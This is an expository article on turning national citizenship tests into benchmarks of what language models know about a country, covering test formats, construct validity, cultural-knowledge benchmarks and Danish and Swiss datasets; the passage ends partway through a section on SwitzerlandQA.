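# Testing what language models know about a country: citizenship tests, other sources of questions, and cultural bias

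## What citizenship tests are and why language models take them

A citizenship test is an official exam on a country's institutions, history and society. Applicants for citizenship must pass it, and some countries also require it of people who only want the right to settle. In most of these exams, applicants study material from the government and then answer twenty to forty-five questions about who makes the laws, which wars the country fought, or what rights its residents have.

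Since at least 2023, researchers have put citizenship test questions to language models. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language; ChatGPT is the best-known product of this kind. The text a model learns from, called its training data, consists of web pages, books, forum posts and official documents, in whatever proportions the developer could collect them. How much a model can tell a user about Denmark without looking anything up depends largely on how much of that text was about Denmark. A citizenship test is an easy first check of that knowledge, because a government has already chosen the facts and written the answers.

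A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Each question, together with any answer options, is an item. The answer key lists the answers that the test's makers count as correct, which may not be all the correct answers. For example, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency in charge of naturalisation, publishes every question and accepted answer for its test in *128 Civics Questions and Answers (2025 version)* (2025). It admits there that other correct answers may exist, but encourages applicants to use the listed ones. One item asks for the country's economic system, and the key lists "capitalism" and "free market economy". "A mixed economy" is also a defensible answer, but an applicant who gave it might not get the point.

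### Five tests compared

The table gives the format of five tests as of 2026.

| Country | Questions | Form | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2025 version) | up to 20, from a list of 128 | oral, no answer options | 12 right (60%) |
| United Kingdom | 24 | multiple choice, 45 minutes | 18 right (75%) |
| Germany | 33, from a pool of 310 | multiple choice, four options, 60 minutes | 17 right (52%) |
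| Denmark | 45: 35 from study material, 5 on recent news, 5 on Danish values | multiple choice, two or three options, 45 minutes | 36 right (80%), including at least 4 of the 5 on values |
| Canada | 20 | multiple choice or true/false, usually online, 45 minutes | 15 right (75%) |

In the American test, unlike the others, an officer reads questions aloud during the naturalisation interview and the applicant answers in their own words. The current version applies to people who applied on or after 20 October 2025. According to USCIS's *Revising Guidance on Naturalization Civics Educational Requirement* (2025), it increased the list from 100 questions to 128, the number an officer may ask from 10 to 20, and the number of right answers an applicant needs from six to 12. The officer stops as soon as the applicant has 12 right or nine wrong. The official test never produces a percentage of the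 kind that researchers report for models, because an applicant who answers the first 12 questions correctly is not asked the other 116.

Eight of the 128 items also have no fixed answer. Four depend on who is currently president, vice president, Speaker of the House or Chief Justice. The other four, such as the name of the state's governor, depend on where the applicant lives, and the key for these mostly reads "answers will vary". A language model has no home state, and its training data ends at some date, so anyone who makes a benchmark from the list has to drop or rewrite these items.

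In the United Kingdom, the questions come from an official handbook. According to the government's guidance, *Life in the UK Test*, people must pass the test for settlement as well as citizenship, and those who fail can retake it as often as they like, for a fee each time.

Germany publishes all its citizenship test questions in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, as an annex to a regulation. The annex, *Gesamtkatalog der für den Einbürgerungstest zugelassenen Prüfungsfragen*, contains 300 general questions on life in democracy, history and responsibility, and people and society, plus ten about the applicant's own federal state. Applicants can practise on the full pool at the federal migration office's website, as the city of Karlsruhe advises them to do. The pass mark is low, at 17 correct answers, and a member of Berlin's parliament objected to it in a written question that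 called the federal government generous.

Denmark has the highest pass mark of the five and the least predictable questions. In the exam paper of 27 May 2025, *Spørgsmål til Indfødsretsprøven* (2025), 35 questions came from the official study material, and applicants could not prepare for the remaining ten in the same way. According to Sprogskolen Kolding, a municipal language school, five of these concern events of the previous six months that the Danish news media covered widely. The other five concern values such as free speech, equality, and the relation between religion and the law. The news site The Local reported in *Citizenship test in Denmark* that the government added the values questions later, with parliament's backing, expanding the exam from 40 questions to 45.

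The Danish test is easier to guess on, though. The day after the May 2025 exam, the Danish parliament's naturalisation committee asked the immigration minister why nine questions had only two options and none had four, when every question in the driving theory test has four (Indfødsretsudvalget, *Spørgsmål 183*, 2025). The other 36 questions had three options, so someone guessing blindly would get 16.5 of the 45 right on average, or 37%. They would get 25% on the German test and close to zero on the American test, which has no options.

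Canada changed the rules for its citizenship test on 9 March 2026, when the immigration department, IRCC, replaced its instructions to officers (IRCC, *Program delivery update*, 2026). Rodrigues and Shank (2026) report in *Canada clarifies citizenship test rules* that applicants now take the test online and by themselves by default, and get three attempts before a hearing instead of two. They add that software assembles each test from a bank of 300 to 400 questions, balancing topic and difficulty. The number of questions on each test and the pass mark stayed the same.

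The Canadian government bases all its citizenship test questions on one study guide, *Discover Canada*, according to its page *Study for the test*. Brunner (2026), in *Still waiting on updated citizenship guide*, writes that the guide is nearly 17 years old and that the government has been promising a new one for a decade. Brunner also objects to how little the guide covers Indigenous peoples and colonialism. A benchmark made from the Canadian test would therefore measure knowledge of Canada as a government booklet described it around 2009.

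The US test may change again. The Department of Homeland Security plans a rule that would define the English and civics requirements more closely and might let outside organisations run the test. It scheduled the proposal for December 2026, with a public comment period to follow (Kang, 2026, *U.S. Citizenship Test Changes Could Raise Bar*). The department has not said whether the questions or the pass mark will change. Researchers already have to name the version of the test when they report a model's score, and they may soon have another version to distinguish.

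### GPT-3 and the Canadian test

In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the law professor Sean Rehaag tested GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on practice questions for Canada's citizenship test. Rehaag, who teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, wrote a program that copied questions and answers from the Toronto Public Library's website and sent the questions to the model. He reported the results in *Can AI Pass Canada’s Citizenship Test?*, a column for the Canadian legal site Slaw. GPT-3 scored between 88% and 92% over several runs, and applicants need 75% to pass. The coding took a couple of hours, most of it spent collecting and cleaning the data.

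Rehaag compared the score with a 2019 poll which found that nine in ten Canadian citizens would fail. Canadians did a little better in a later survey by the polling firm Leger, in which 23% got at least seven of ten questions right and the average score was 49% (Daily Hive, 2024). Seven out of ten is below the pass mark, so at most 23% would have passed.

This comparison is lopsided because the people in the polls had presumably not opened the study guide, while GPT-3 is closer to an applicant who has studied. Its training data included a huge amount of web text, which may have contained the guide and perhaps even the library's practice questions with their answers. Real applicants have used the guide, and those who prepare tend to pass; in Germany more than 90% do, according to the government. GPT-3 also answered only practice questions, not the test that applicants take.

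Rehaag's conclusions were mainly about the test. If most citizens cannot pass it and a machine can, then "maybe whatever the test is testing isn't that important". The test also keeps some marginalised permanent residents from becoming citizens, and Rehaag found it hard to imagine what good that does.

The part of this argument about people seems much stronger than the part about machines. If most citizens live as citizens without knowing these facts, that is a reason to doubt that newcomers need them, and it was a reason before GPT-3 existed. A program's ability to recall the facts adds rather little. A reader made roughly this point about calculators in a comment under the column. Schools take them away to find out what pupils have learned, and nobody concludes that arithmetic has stopped mattering. A defender of the test could also reply that its purpose is to get people to read the booklet,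 in which case it hardly matters who else could pass.

In the trial, a model that is now many generations old correctly answered about nine in ten questions, in English, about a large and well-documented country. A test that easy cannot distinguish between the strong models of December 2026. It might still distinguish between small models, or between models answering in languages with much less text available. Much of the later interest in citizenship questions came from evaluators who work in such languages.

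### The trouble with translated American questions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which was for several years the standard measure of a model's general knowledge. It consists of nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Students gathered them from free online sources, including practice material for American exams. A good deal of the test is about the United States. US history and US foreign policy are separate subjects, and the largest subject, professional law, follows the American bar exam and supplies more than 1,500 of the roughly 14,000 questions in the main test set.

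Developers who needed a benchmark in another language often translated MMLU. This is quick, and with a good translation it works tolerably well for algebra or organic chemistry. It works poorly for law and history, though the final score doesn't show it. For example, a question about whether a police search violated the Fourth Amendment is still about American police when it is translated into perfect Danish. A model can answer it correctly without knowing when a Danish officer can enter a home, and gets no credit for knowing Danish law thoroughly.

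For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou, Fourrier and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, fifty from each subject, and mark those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They marked 28%. Among the questions that require geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The 28% is not a count of American questions, since it can include questions on European history or a religion's customs, but it gives a rough estimate of how much of MMLU translation cannot make neutral.

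Singh and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed depending on whether they used all the questions or only the culture-dependent ones. The choice of questions can therefore affect which model ranks higher, even when every model takes the same test. The other 72% of the benchmark covers mathematics, science and similar subjects, so even a perfectly fair ranking on those questions would not help someone who wants to know whether a model understands how a Danish municipality works.

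Citizenship tests are a convenient source of questions for testing language models. Officials write the questions in the country's own language, about the country itself, and supply the answers. Past exams are often public, so collecting them takes little work. For example, *citizenship-test-da*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, holds 605 questions that a thesis project took from Danish exams of 2019 to 2023. EuroEval, a public comparison of language models in European languages, has since replaced translated MMLU with questions of this kind for some of its languages. The exams have their own slant, because a state chose what goes in them.

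### What people do with the results

Some people use these scores to choose a model. A ministry or city that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions will have several candidates, all of which write fluent German or Danish, and that fluency makes gaps in their knowledge hard to spot. A set of local questions can at least expose a model that confuses the federal parliament with the state one before residents rely on it. Such questions are better for ruling models out than for picking the best one, because residents mostly ask practical questions, such as which form to file, and rarely ask what the stripes on the flag mean.

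Developers of national models use the scores differently, to justify their funding and to guide development. Several countries have paid for their own language models, including Switzerland, where public institutions released the open model Apertus in 2025. Such a project has to show that it offers something a large American or Chinese model lacks, and knowledge of the country is an obvious candidate. During development, if a team adds a national library's newspapers to the training data and the score on history questions does not change, the newspapers may not be what the model was missing.

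Comparing a model's knowledge of different countries is the most tempting use of citizenship tests and the hardest to do properly. The Danish test gives two or three options per question and the American list gives none, so a score of 85% on one isn't equivalent to 85% on the other. A gap between a model's scores could come from the options, the difficulty of the questions or the age of the study guide as easily as from what the model knows. A researcher needs questions of the same form and similar difficulty for each country, but the governments that wrote these exams had no reason to coordinate.

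## Deciding what the evaluation should measure

A construct is the quality a test is meant to measure, such as civic knowledge, reading ability or anxiety. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so test makers choose questions, count the right answers and hope the count tracks it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct rather than something else. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of things like personality.

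For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did. About 38% took questions from human exams or other existing material, as anyone who uses a citizenship test does. Bean and colleagues point out that such questions reflect choices examiners made with human test-takers in mind. For instance, a maths exam without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how it will do with harder numbers.

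A recent audit of NormAd, a benchmark about etiquette, shows how poorly a score can reflect what a benchmark is meant to measure. NormAd contains 2,615 short stories from 75 countries, and a model has to judge whether someone's behaviour in each story is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The prompt includes either a specific rule of etiquette or only the name of a country. Across seven models, average accuracy fell from 78% with the rule to 55% with the country alone. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this drop came from how the "neither" stories were made, rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge of etiquette. NormAd's makers had paired each of these stories with a rule from a different culture, so "neither" means that the rule does not apply. A model given only a country's name can't tell that the rule is irrelevant, because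 it never sees the rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model from 2026, got none of the "neither" stories right in that condition, but it was still good at telling acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in the other stories.

### Five things that "knowing a country" can mean

Citizenship tests have a cruder version of this problem, because "knowing a country" covers several kinds of knowledge, and having one kind doesn't guarantee having the others. The table gives one question of each kind about voting in Australia, where it is compulsory.

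| Construct | Question | Expected answer | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic facts | Do adult citizens have to vote in federal elections? | Yes | The model has learned a rule of the electoral system |
| Cultural heritage | Which David Williamson play takes place at a party on the night of the 1969 federal election? | *Don's Party* | It has learned about a well-known Australian work |
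| Everyday practice | What do many voters buy to eat at the polling place? | A sausage in bread | It has picked up a custom that no law requires |
| Practical guidance | I'm a citizen and moved from Brisbane to Perth two months ago. What must I do to vote in the next federal election? | Update my address with the Australian Electoral Commission before the roll closes | It can apply the current rules to one person's situation |
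| Values | Should voting be compulsory? | Yes | It knows the state's position, or happens to share it |

Someone who has lived in Melbourne for thirty years will know about the sausage and may never have heard of the play. A model could easily know the play but not the sausage, since people write essays about plays and rarely explain the sausage. The practical question is the closest to what residents ask a government chatbot, and the only one whose answer depends on who is asking. A model that knows voting is compulsory could still send the person asking to the wrong office.

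### Why values questions are different

The main difference between the civic question and the values question in the table is the word "should". An evaluator can check the civic answer in the electoral law, but no document settles whether voting should be compulsory. Australians disagree, and most democracies have decided against it. The "correct" answer to a values question is the one the state endorses.

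*Integration Requirements and Citizenship Tests* similarly separates questions about legal rules ("what is right") from questions about customs and social norms ("what is good") in its analysis of tests from Germany, the Netherlands, Austria, the United Kingdom and the United States. It finds that in almost all these countries the content fits political liberalism, roughly the view that a state should hold people to common rules and leave them to decide how to live. The distinction is useful to evaluators because they can often turn a question about values into one about law. For example, they can replace "Should parents be allowed to hit their children?", which calls for an opinion, with "Does the law allow parents to hit their children?", which has an answer that anyone can look up.

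Without that rewording, a right answer is weak evidence of what a model knows. Developers train their models to give answers that people approve of, and the big commercial models tend to favour free speech and equality wherever the user lives. Such a model could probably pass the values part of the Danish test even if its training data included nothing about Denmark.

It is also doubtful whether a model's answers reveal stable values of its own. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. The questionnaires include statements that point in opposite directions, so someone who agrees with "I enjoy parties" should disagree with "I avoid crowds". People's answers to the two kinds of statement had correlations between -0.69 and -0.82. The models' correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so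 models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite. Habits of responding, such as a tendency to say yes, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

The Danish exam has a separate pass mark for its values questions, and applicants who miss it can be refused citizenship even if they do well on the rest. A researcher who reports a single percentage for the whole exam doesn't show how the model did on those questions.

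### Where civic knowledge fits into culture

Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 papers on culture and language technology, and sorted them with a taxonomy based largely on anthropology. They define culture as the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share and that change as those people interact. The taxonomy has eleven elements in three branches:

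- **Ideational:** concepts (such as a dish or a holiday), knowledge, values, norms and morals, and artifacts such as poems and films.
- **Linguistic:** dialects, and styles, registers and genres.
- **Social:** relationships, context, communicative goals such as apologising or persuading, and demographics.

Civic knowledge belongs under "knowledge", which Liu and colleagues define as information that people acquire through education or practical experience. Their example is local agricultural knowledge, which is quite different from knowledge of a constitution. Heritage falls mostly under artifacts, and values are a separate element. Everyday practice is spread over concepts, norms and the common-sense part of knowledge. Practical guidance doesn't fit under any single element, since it is a task that draws on several.

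A test of civic facts therefore covers part of one of the eleven elements. Liu and colleagues make a related criticism of the many national benchmarks modelled on MMLU, the general-knowledge test that developers used to translate. They say most of these benchmarks draw on standard exams and textbooks and cover little of the rest of culture, such as dialect or regional differences. In China, for example, tofu pudding is typically sweet in the south and salty in the north, and a question with one national answer can't capture this difference.

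Other classifications cover government even less. The benchmark *MSQA* (2026) divides its 1,064 questions about many cultures into history and collective memory, beliefs and values, social norms, language, and cultural products. Its description of the hardest tier mentions institutional knowledge alongside folklore.

Civic knowledge still matters. Liu and colleagues set out to classify culture, and a state isn't a culture. Australian electoral law applies to a Greek-speaking family in Melbourne and a cattle farmer in Queensland, who may have little else in common. A ministry choosing a chatbot has good reason to care whether it knows the law, even if the ministry has no interest in local customs.

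### Tests of everyday knowledge

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers everyday knowledge that people rarely write down because everyone around them already has it, such as what preschool children eat as a snack. Native speakers wrote 500 question templates about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and at least five people from each place supplied answers. The dataset has about 52,600 question-answer pairs covering 16 countries and regions in 13 languages.

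Sixteen models available in 2024 averaged 79% on short-answer questions about the United States in English and 12% on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. The 12% reflects both knowledge of Ethiopia and command of Amharic, and the models did better on Ethiopia when the questions were in English. For China and Spain, they did better in the local language than in English. GPT-4, the best of the 16, often answered questions about food in West Java with "seblak", one of the region's most famous dishes, regardless of the question. Most of its wrong answers about North Korea described South Korea.

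Nobody can look these answers up in a law. On average, 3.16 of the five annotators, or 63%, gave the most common answer to a question. Myung and colleagues accept a short answer if it matches any that the annotators gave, so a model can lose the point for describing something that plenty of people in the country do if none of the five annotators mentioned it.

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 17 more pairs of language and place. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions and 92.7% on the multiple-choice ones. For Morocco, it got 31% of the short answers right in Arabic and 85% of the multiple-choice questions. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions are answers that people gave in other countries, so a model only has to recognise which option sounds Moroccan. Strict marking also explains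 some of the difference. When one team had people re-mark its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. More recent models did not obviously help. The best team on short answers gave GPT-5.2 a collection of cultural documents to consult and also averaged 59.5%.

In *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at what multiple choice measures. Their benchmark has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, on 17 topics from food to greetings. They kept a question only if at least four of five local annotators agreed on an answer. In the easy version, the model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it judges each option true or false separately and must get all four right to score the point. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one. People scored 92.4%.

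Chiu and colleagues suspected that models were answering the easy version partly by association. To check, they used a program that ignored the question and picked the option closest in meaning to the country's name, such as chopsticks for China. It scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the hard version, models averaged 21% on questions with several right answers and 50% on the rest, while people's scores differed by only six points. A model that has learned only the most typical answer will miss, for example, that Chinese people use spoons as well as chopsticks.

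Performance on one kind of knowledge is also a poor guide to performance on another in newer models. *PUMA* (2026) tests models with images and documents from Poland. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, scored 76 on images of history and culture and 62 on contemporary life. The questions about contemporary life may just be harder, but a difference in difficulty alone should leave the models in roughly the same order on both, and the order sometimes changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on history and culture (54 to 50) but lower on contemporary life (26 to 40). Part of this reversal may be unrelated to knowledge of Poland, for instance if one model is less willing to name people in photographs. Whatever the cause, a single score for "knowledge of Poland" would hide the reversal.

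### The objection that citizenship tests do not measure culture

Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) object to using the Danish citizenship test to measure knowledge of Danish culture. They point out that models have probably seen the test and its answers online, but they consider it more important that the state designed the test to check civic compliance and the basic knowledge it expects of new citizens. Anyone who uses it to measure culture therefore adopts what they call a "narrow, politically contingent definition of culture". Their own benchmark, *Daisy*, consists of questions about works in an official canon of Danish culture from 2006.

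Calling the test "narrow" seems right, but only some parts of it are "politically contingent". The number of seats in the Danish parliament is the same whoever is in government, but politicians chose to include questions about values, and a different majority might not have. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that politicians also commissioned the canon, and don't claim that it settles who gets to define culture. They prefer it because it consists of art, music and design instead of administrative facts.

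The line they draw between cultural and other knowledge is also debatable. They criticise another Danish benchmark, DaKultur, for including a participant's question about whether people may pick mushrooms in the forest, because they consider this legal or practical knowledge. That standard would exclude much of what an immigrant would call getting to know Denmark.

An evaluator can accept most of the objection and keep using the test by claiming to measure only civic knowledge. A driving theory test can likewise leave out engine repair without being defective. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers state what they measure and acknowledge what they exclude. The narrower claim also matches what at least one government wanted from its test, since USCIS planned questions about concepts such as the rule of law and the rights and responsibilities of citizens for an earlier redesign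 of the American test.

I think this reply succeeds only for civic questions, and citizenship tests contain many that are not civic. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) mentions questions about how to stop young people playing tricks at Halloween and until what time people play jokes on April Fool's Day. The post expresses doubt that such knowledge is essential for a citizen. Both questions would fit quite well in BLEnD.

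Other questions are civic but have little to do with the particular country. Freedom of religion means much the same in Denmark and Canada, so a model can answer from a general knowledge of democracies. Ohashi and Iyatomi (2026), in *Conceptual Cultural Index*, propose a way to measure how specific a statement is to a country. They have a language model estimate, from 0 to 1, how common the statement is in that country, and subtract the average estimate for other countries. An index near 1 means the statement is specific to the country, and an index near 0 means it is just as common elsewhere. Of 1,119 questions from a Japanese common-sense benchmark, 583 had an index of 0.1 or lower. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model from 2024, answered 94% of those correctly, and 87% of the 173 questions with an index between 0.8 and 0.9. Its overall score of 90% therefore mostly reflects knowledge that is not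 especially Japanese.

The index depends on a model's estimates of what is common where, which is awkward when the evaluation is meant to test what models know about countries. For a few hundred citizenship questions, it would be simpler to have two people who know the country label each question as civic, heritage, everyday, practical or values, and mark those that would have the same answer in any democracy. The evaluator could then publish a separate score for each group.

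### Political knowledge in people who become citizens

Civic questions have long been used to test people, and some researchers have studied whether becoming a citizen makes immigrants better informed. The best evidence comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by secret ballot. *Naturalization Fosters the Long-Term Political Integration of Immigrants* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono, 2015) compared applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. The two groups were similar in age, education and years of residence, so a later difference between them was probably due to citizenship.

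In 2013 and 2014, the researchers interviewed 772 applicants by phone and asked them to name the Swiss president and to say how many signatures a federal popular initiative needs. Those without citizenship got 24% right on average. Citizenship raised this by 16 percentage points in the simplest analysis and by 47 in the least precise one, which relied on the closest votes. In another survey, people who had been Swiss since birth got about 52% right on similar questions. The new citizens had been citizens for 13 years on average, so they were not just remembering what they had learned for an interview.

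The losers ended up knowing less than the winners, although both had gone through the same application process. This is evidence for the effect of citizenship, but it doesn't show that exams help.

A German study addresses more directly whether stricter rules help. Kuhlmann (2026), in *Becoming an Informed Citizen*, used a 2017 survey to compare naturalised citizens of Turkish and Soviet origin, who had come under different naturalisation rules. The Turkish group knew more about politics, and differences in German proficiency did not seem to explain the gap. Turkish immigrants also had a harder route to citizenship, whereas many immigrants from the former Soviet Union were ethnic Germans who received it almost automatically. That may explain the gap, but the groups differ in many other ways, and Germany introduced its citizenship test only in 2008, when many of these people were already citizens.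 Street, in *The Political Effects of Immigrant Naturalization*, followed immigrants in Germany over time and found that naturalisation can promote political integration, especially among people who become citizens as young adults. None of the three studies isolates the effect of an exam.

The Swiss questions also show why a civic score means something different for a person than for a model. Switzerland has a new president every year, so a person who knows the name has probably been following the news and may well vote. Political scientists can therefore learn quite a lot from two questions. A language model that gives the right name has come across it in recent enough training data, and its answer doesn't indicate any wider interest in Swiss politics. An evaluator needs separate questions to test whether the model also understands Swiss referendums.

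## Taking questions from official citizenship exams

Turning a citizenship exam into a benchmark is mostly clerical work, because the government has already written the questions and answers. The amount of work depends on what the government publishes. Denmark releases its past papers, while Germany and the United States publish every question in advance. The United Kingdom does neither, so people who want British questions usually take them from practice websites.

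### How an exam becomes a dataset

SIRI, the Danish agency that runs the exams, puts the full papers online after each sitting. The Copenhagen Post's *SIRI has published the full versions of the citizenship and permanent residence permit tests* describes one such release. Besides the 45-question citizenship test, SIRI sets an exam for people who want permanent residence, which has 25 questions according to *Medborgerskabsprøven*, a guide by the language school UCplus Dansk. Both exams take place twice a year, so Denmark now produces about 140 questions annually.

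The 605 questions in the thesis dataset *citizenship-test-da* come from both exams. The nine rounds between June 2019 and May 2023 would have produced about that many, so few can be missing. The exam papers are PDFs, and copying text from a PDF tends to split words and add stray characters. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, its maker cleaned the text semi-automatically, using a small Danish language model that estimates how likely a word is given the two words before it. Such a model can help correct "Folke tinget" to "Folketinget", the Danish parliament. The maker did not remove duplicates, so a question that appeared in three exams counts three times.

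*danish-citizen-tests* contains 720 questions that Dan Saattrup Nielsen extracted with a script from the exam papers of 2016 to 2023. One question, from summer 2020, is whether a judge may wear religious symbols in a Danish courtroom (the answer is no). The two exams contained closer to 1,000 questions over those years, so this set leaves some out, but it has better labels. Each question is labelled with the exam, the year, the sitting and its number on the paper, so an evaluator can keep the two exams apart or rebuild a whole paper. The labels also show how old a question is, which matters for current affairs because a question from 2019 is no longer about recent events.

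Germany and the United States publish their complete question pools, so evaluators don't have to collect past exam papers. A model that knows all 310 answers for a German federal state would pass any test an applicant there could get. But developers' web crawlers can also find the pools, so models have probably trained on them.

Practice questions are the least reliable source. Rehaag's trial of GPT-3 used some from a public library. For the British test, a GitHub repository named *Life in the UK Test* contains the questions and answers of 15 practice tests, copied from a website on 4 July 2019. No official has checked such questions. Their writers may have misread the handbook or included wrong options that are too easy to rule out. Copies also go out of date. For example, a file from 2019 still lists the monarch who reigned until 2022.

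### What makes official questions attractive

An official exam probably saves researchers the most trouble by supplying an agreed answer key. The Danish exam has one official answer per question, so a program can mark thousands of responses without human judges. BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, had to decide how to handle frequent disagreement among its annotators. Official questions may also persuade officials, because a ministry would find it awkward to dismiss a test that its own government sets for immigrants.

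Citizenship exam questions also take little work to collect. BLEnD had to recruit people in every place it covered, whereas a student with a script can collect 605 Danish questions that already have answers.

The exams also provide a human pass mark. The Danish exam for permanent residence requires 20 right answers out of 25, according to UCplus Dansk, and the citizenship exam requires 36 out of 45. Both are 80%, which makes 80% a natural but rough threshold for a dataset that mixes the two. A model that would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly would pass a random 45-question paper only about 59% of the time, because some papers would happen to contain more of the questions it gets wrong. To pass 19 times out of 20, it would need to answer about 88% of all possible questions correctly, and that ignores the separate pass mark for questions on values.

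### Small pools, narrow syllabuses and unclear rights

A single exam paper has too few questions to compare models reliably. If the questions are a sample of everything an examiner could ask, a score of 80% on 45 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. On 605 questions the margin is about three points, which is small enough to tell a weak model from a strong one but too large to rank two good models that score a point apart.

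Adding more past exams helps less than one would expect from the number of questions added. Most of the Danish questions come from the same study booklet, so after a few years the examiners are asking about the same pages again. The extra questions measure more precisely how well a model knows the booklet, but they add little information about its broader knowledge of Denmark.

The booklet's contents may not be worth knowing. *A Bad Pub Quiz* (2022), the opening chapter of a book on the British test, says the test was originally meant to check people's ability to "integrate and to become active citizens". The chapter's title echoes a 2013 newspaper headline that Brooks also cites in *The Life in the UK citizenship test*. If the critics are right that the exam has drifted into trivia, a benchmark made from it will also test trivia.

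Copyright is a less visible problem. SIRI permitted the publication of *citizenship-test-da* as an appendix to one thesis, "for this specific purpose". Saattrup Nielsen released questions from the same agency's exam papers under CC0, which waives all rights and lets anyone use the material for any purpose. Only the rights holder can waive these rights, so a company that wants to build on the Danish questions has some reason to ask SIRI first. The German questions are safer to use because they are part of a regulation, which German copyright law does not protect. Works of the US federal government have no copyright in the United States.

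### The Danoliterate benchmark

Vejlgaard Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2025), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, made the 605 Danish questions one of eight tasks in Danoliterate, a 2024 benchmark. It measures competence in Danish language and culture, which they call Danoliteracy. In another task, the model writes answers to questions from social media. GPT-4 and Claude Opus models, then the strongest from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranked highest overall.

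Vejlgaard Holm and colleagues compared the ranking with Danish speakers' preferences among 18 models. The correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With so few models, this estimate is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.9. The ranking was based on the benchmark's combined score, so the citizenship questions may have contributed little to the correlation.

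Models that did well on one of the eight tasks generally did well on the rest. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who were good at one school subject tended to be good at others, and proposed a general ability, *g*, to explain this. Vejlgaard Holm and colleagues suggest that models have something similar in Danish. According to the abstract, one factor explains 95% of the variation in performance, but a principal component analysis in the body of the paper gives 75%.

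The two figures probably measure different things. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the eight scores that captures the most variation between models. Its 75% is a share of all the variation, including variation that is specific to one task or due to chance. Factor analysis separates out those parts and models only the variation the tasks have in common. A share of the common variation is usually higher, which would explain the 95%.

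If a single factor really explained 95% of the variation on every task, an evaluator could drop the citizenship questions and still rank the models almost as well. At 75%, the citizenship questions could add more information. For illustration, if every pair of tasks had the same correlation, *r*, the first component would explain (1 + 7*r*)/8 of the variation. A figure of 75% then corresponds to an *r* of about 0.71, and roughly 29% of the variation in citizenship scores would be separate from the common factor. With 605 questions, chance would account for little of this, as long as the models' scores were well spread out. But the real correlations surely differ from task to task, and the share of the remaining variation that belongs to the citizenship test can't be calculated from the overall figure of 75%.

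One would also expect a strong common factor in a very mixed group of models. Height predicts vocabulary extremely well among children aged two to sixteen, because both increase with age, but it predicts almost nothing among ten-year-olds. Small and large models likewise differ in nearly everything at once. To find out whether the citizenship test is useful, one would have to compare models of similar general ability, which are also the ones a buyer is likely to be choosing between.

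### SwitzerlandQA

A developer who finds the exams too short can write more questions of a similar kind. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* to test whether Apertus, the open model from Swiss public institutions, could serve as a basis for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. Their benchmark, SwitzerlandQA, has 9,167 four-option questions in each of five languages: German, French, Italian, Romansh and English. There are at least 200 questions for each of the 26 cantons.

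The questions cover geography, history, social life, political life and insurance, five subjects that the team took from naturalisation exams, civic education and integration material. Insurance is perhaps the most useful of these. Health insurance is compulsory in Switzerland, and each canton has its own rules for subsidising premiums, so a newcomer may well ask a chatbot about them.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues used questions from naturalisation exams where they could get them. They also wrote to the cantons' cultural departments for material, and ended up with 107 official sources, including handbooks, civic guides and municipal archives. Where they had too few questions, they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write new ones in English from the official documents. They then translated the whole set automatically and checked a sample. Their description does not give the proportion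 of exam questions to generated ones.

This method produces enough questions and bases them on official documents, but no examiner has approved their wording or their wrong options. Translation adds another risk, because Swiss institutions don't have uniform names. In the city of Zurich the *Gemeinderat* is the parliament, while in many smaller communes it is the executive. An English question about a "municipal council" could therefore have the wrong meaning when translated into German. Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider most of the translations generally reliable but warn of errors in Romansh, for which there are few language resources. They also acknowledge that the benchmark covers some cantons in more depth because those cantons document themselves much better.

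#### Whether a commune's population is civic knowledge

SwitzerlandQA has national, cantonal and communal questions, with most of the emphasis on the cantons. The national example asks for Switzerland's highest mountain, the cantonal one asks what led to Appenzell's excommunication in the early fifteenth century, and the communal one asks for the population of St. Sulpice in 2023.

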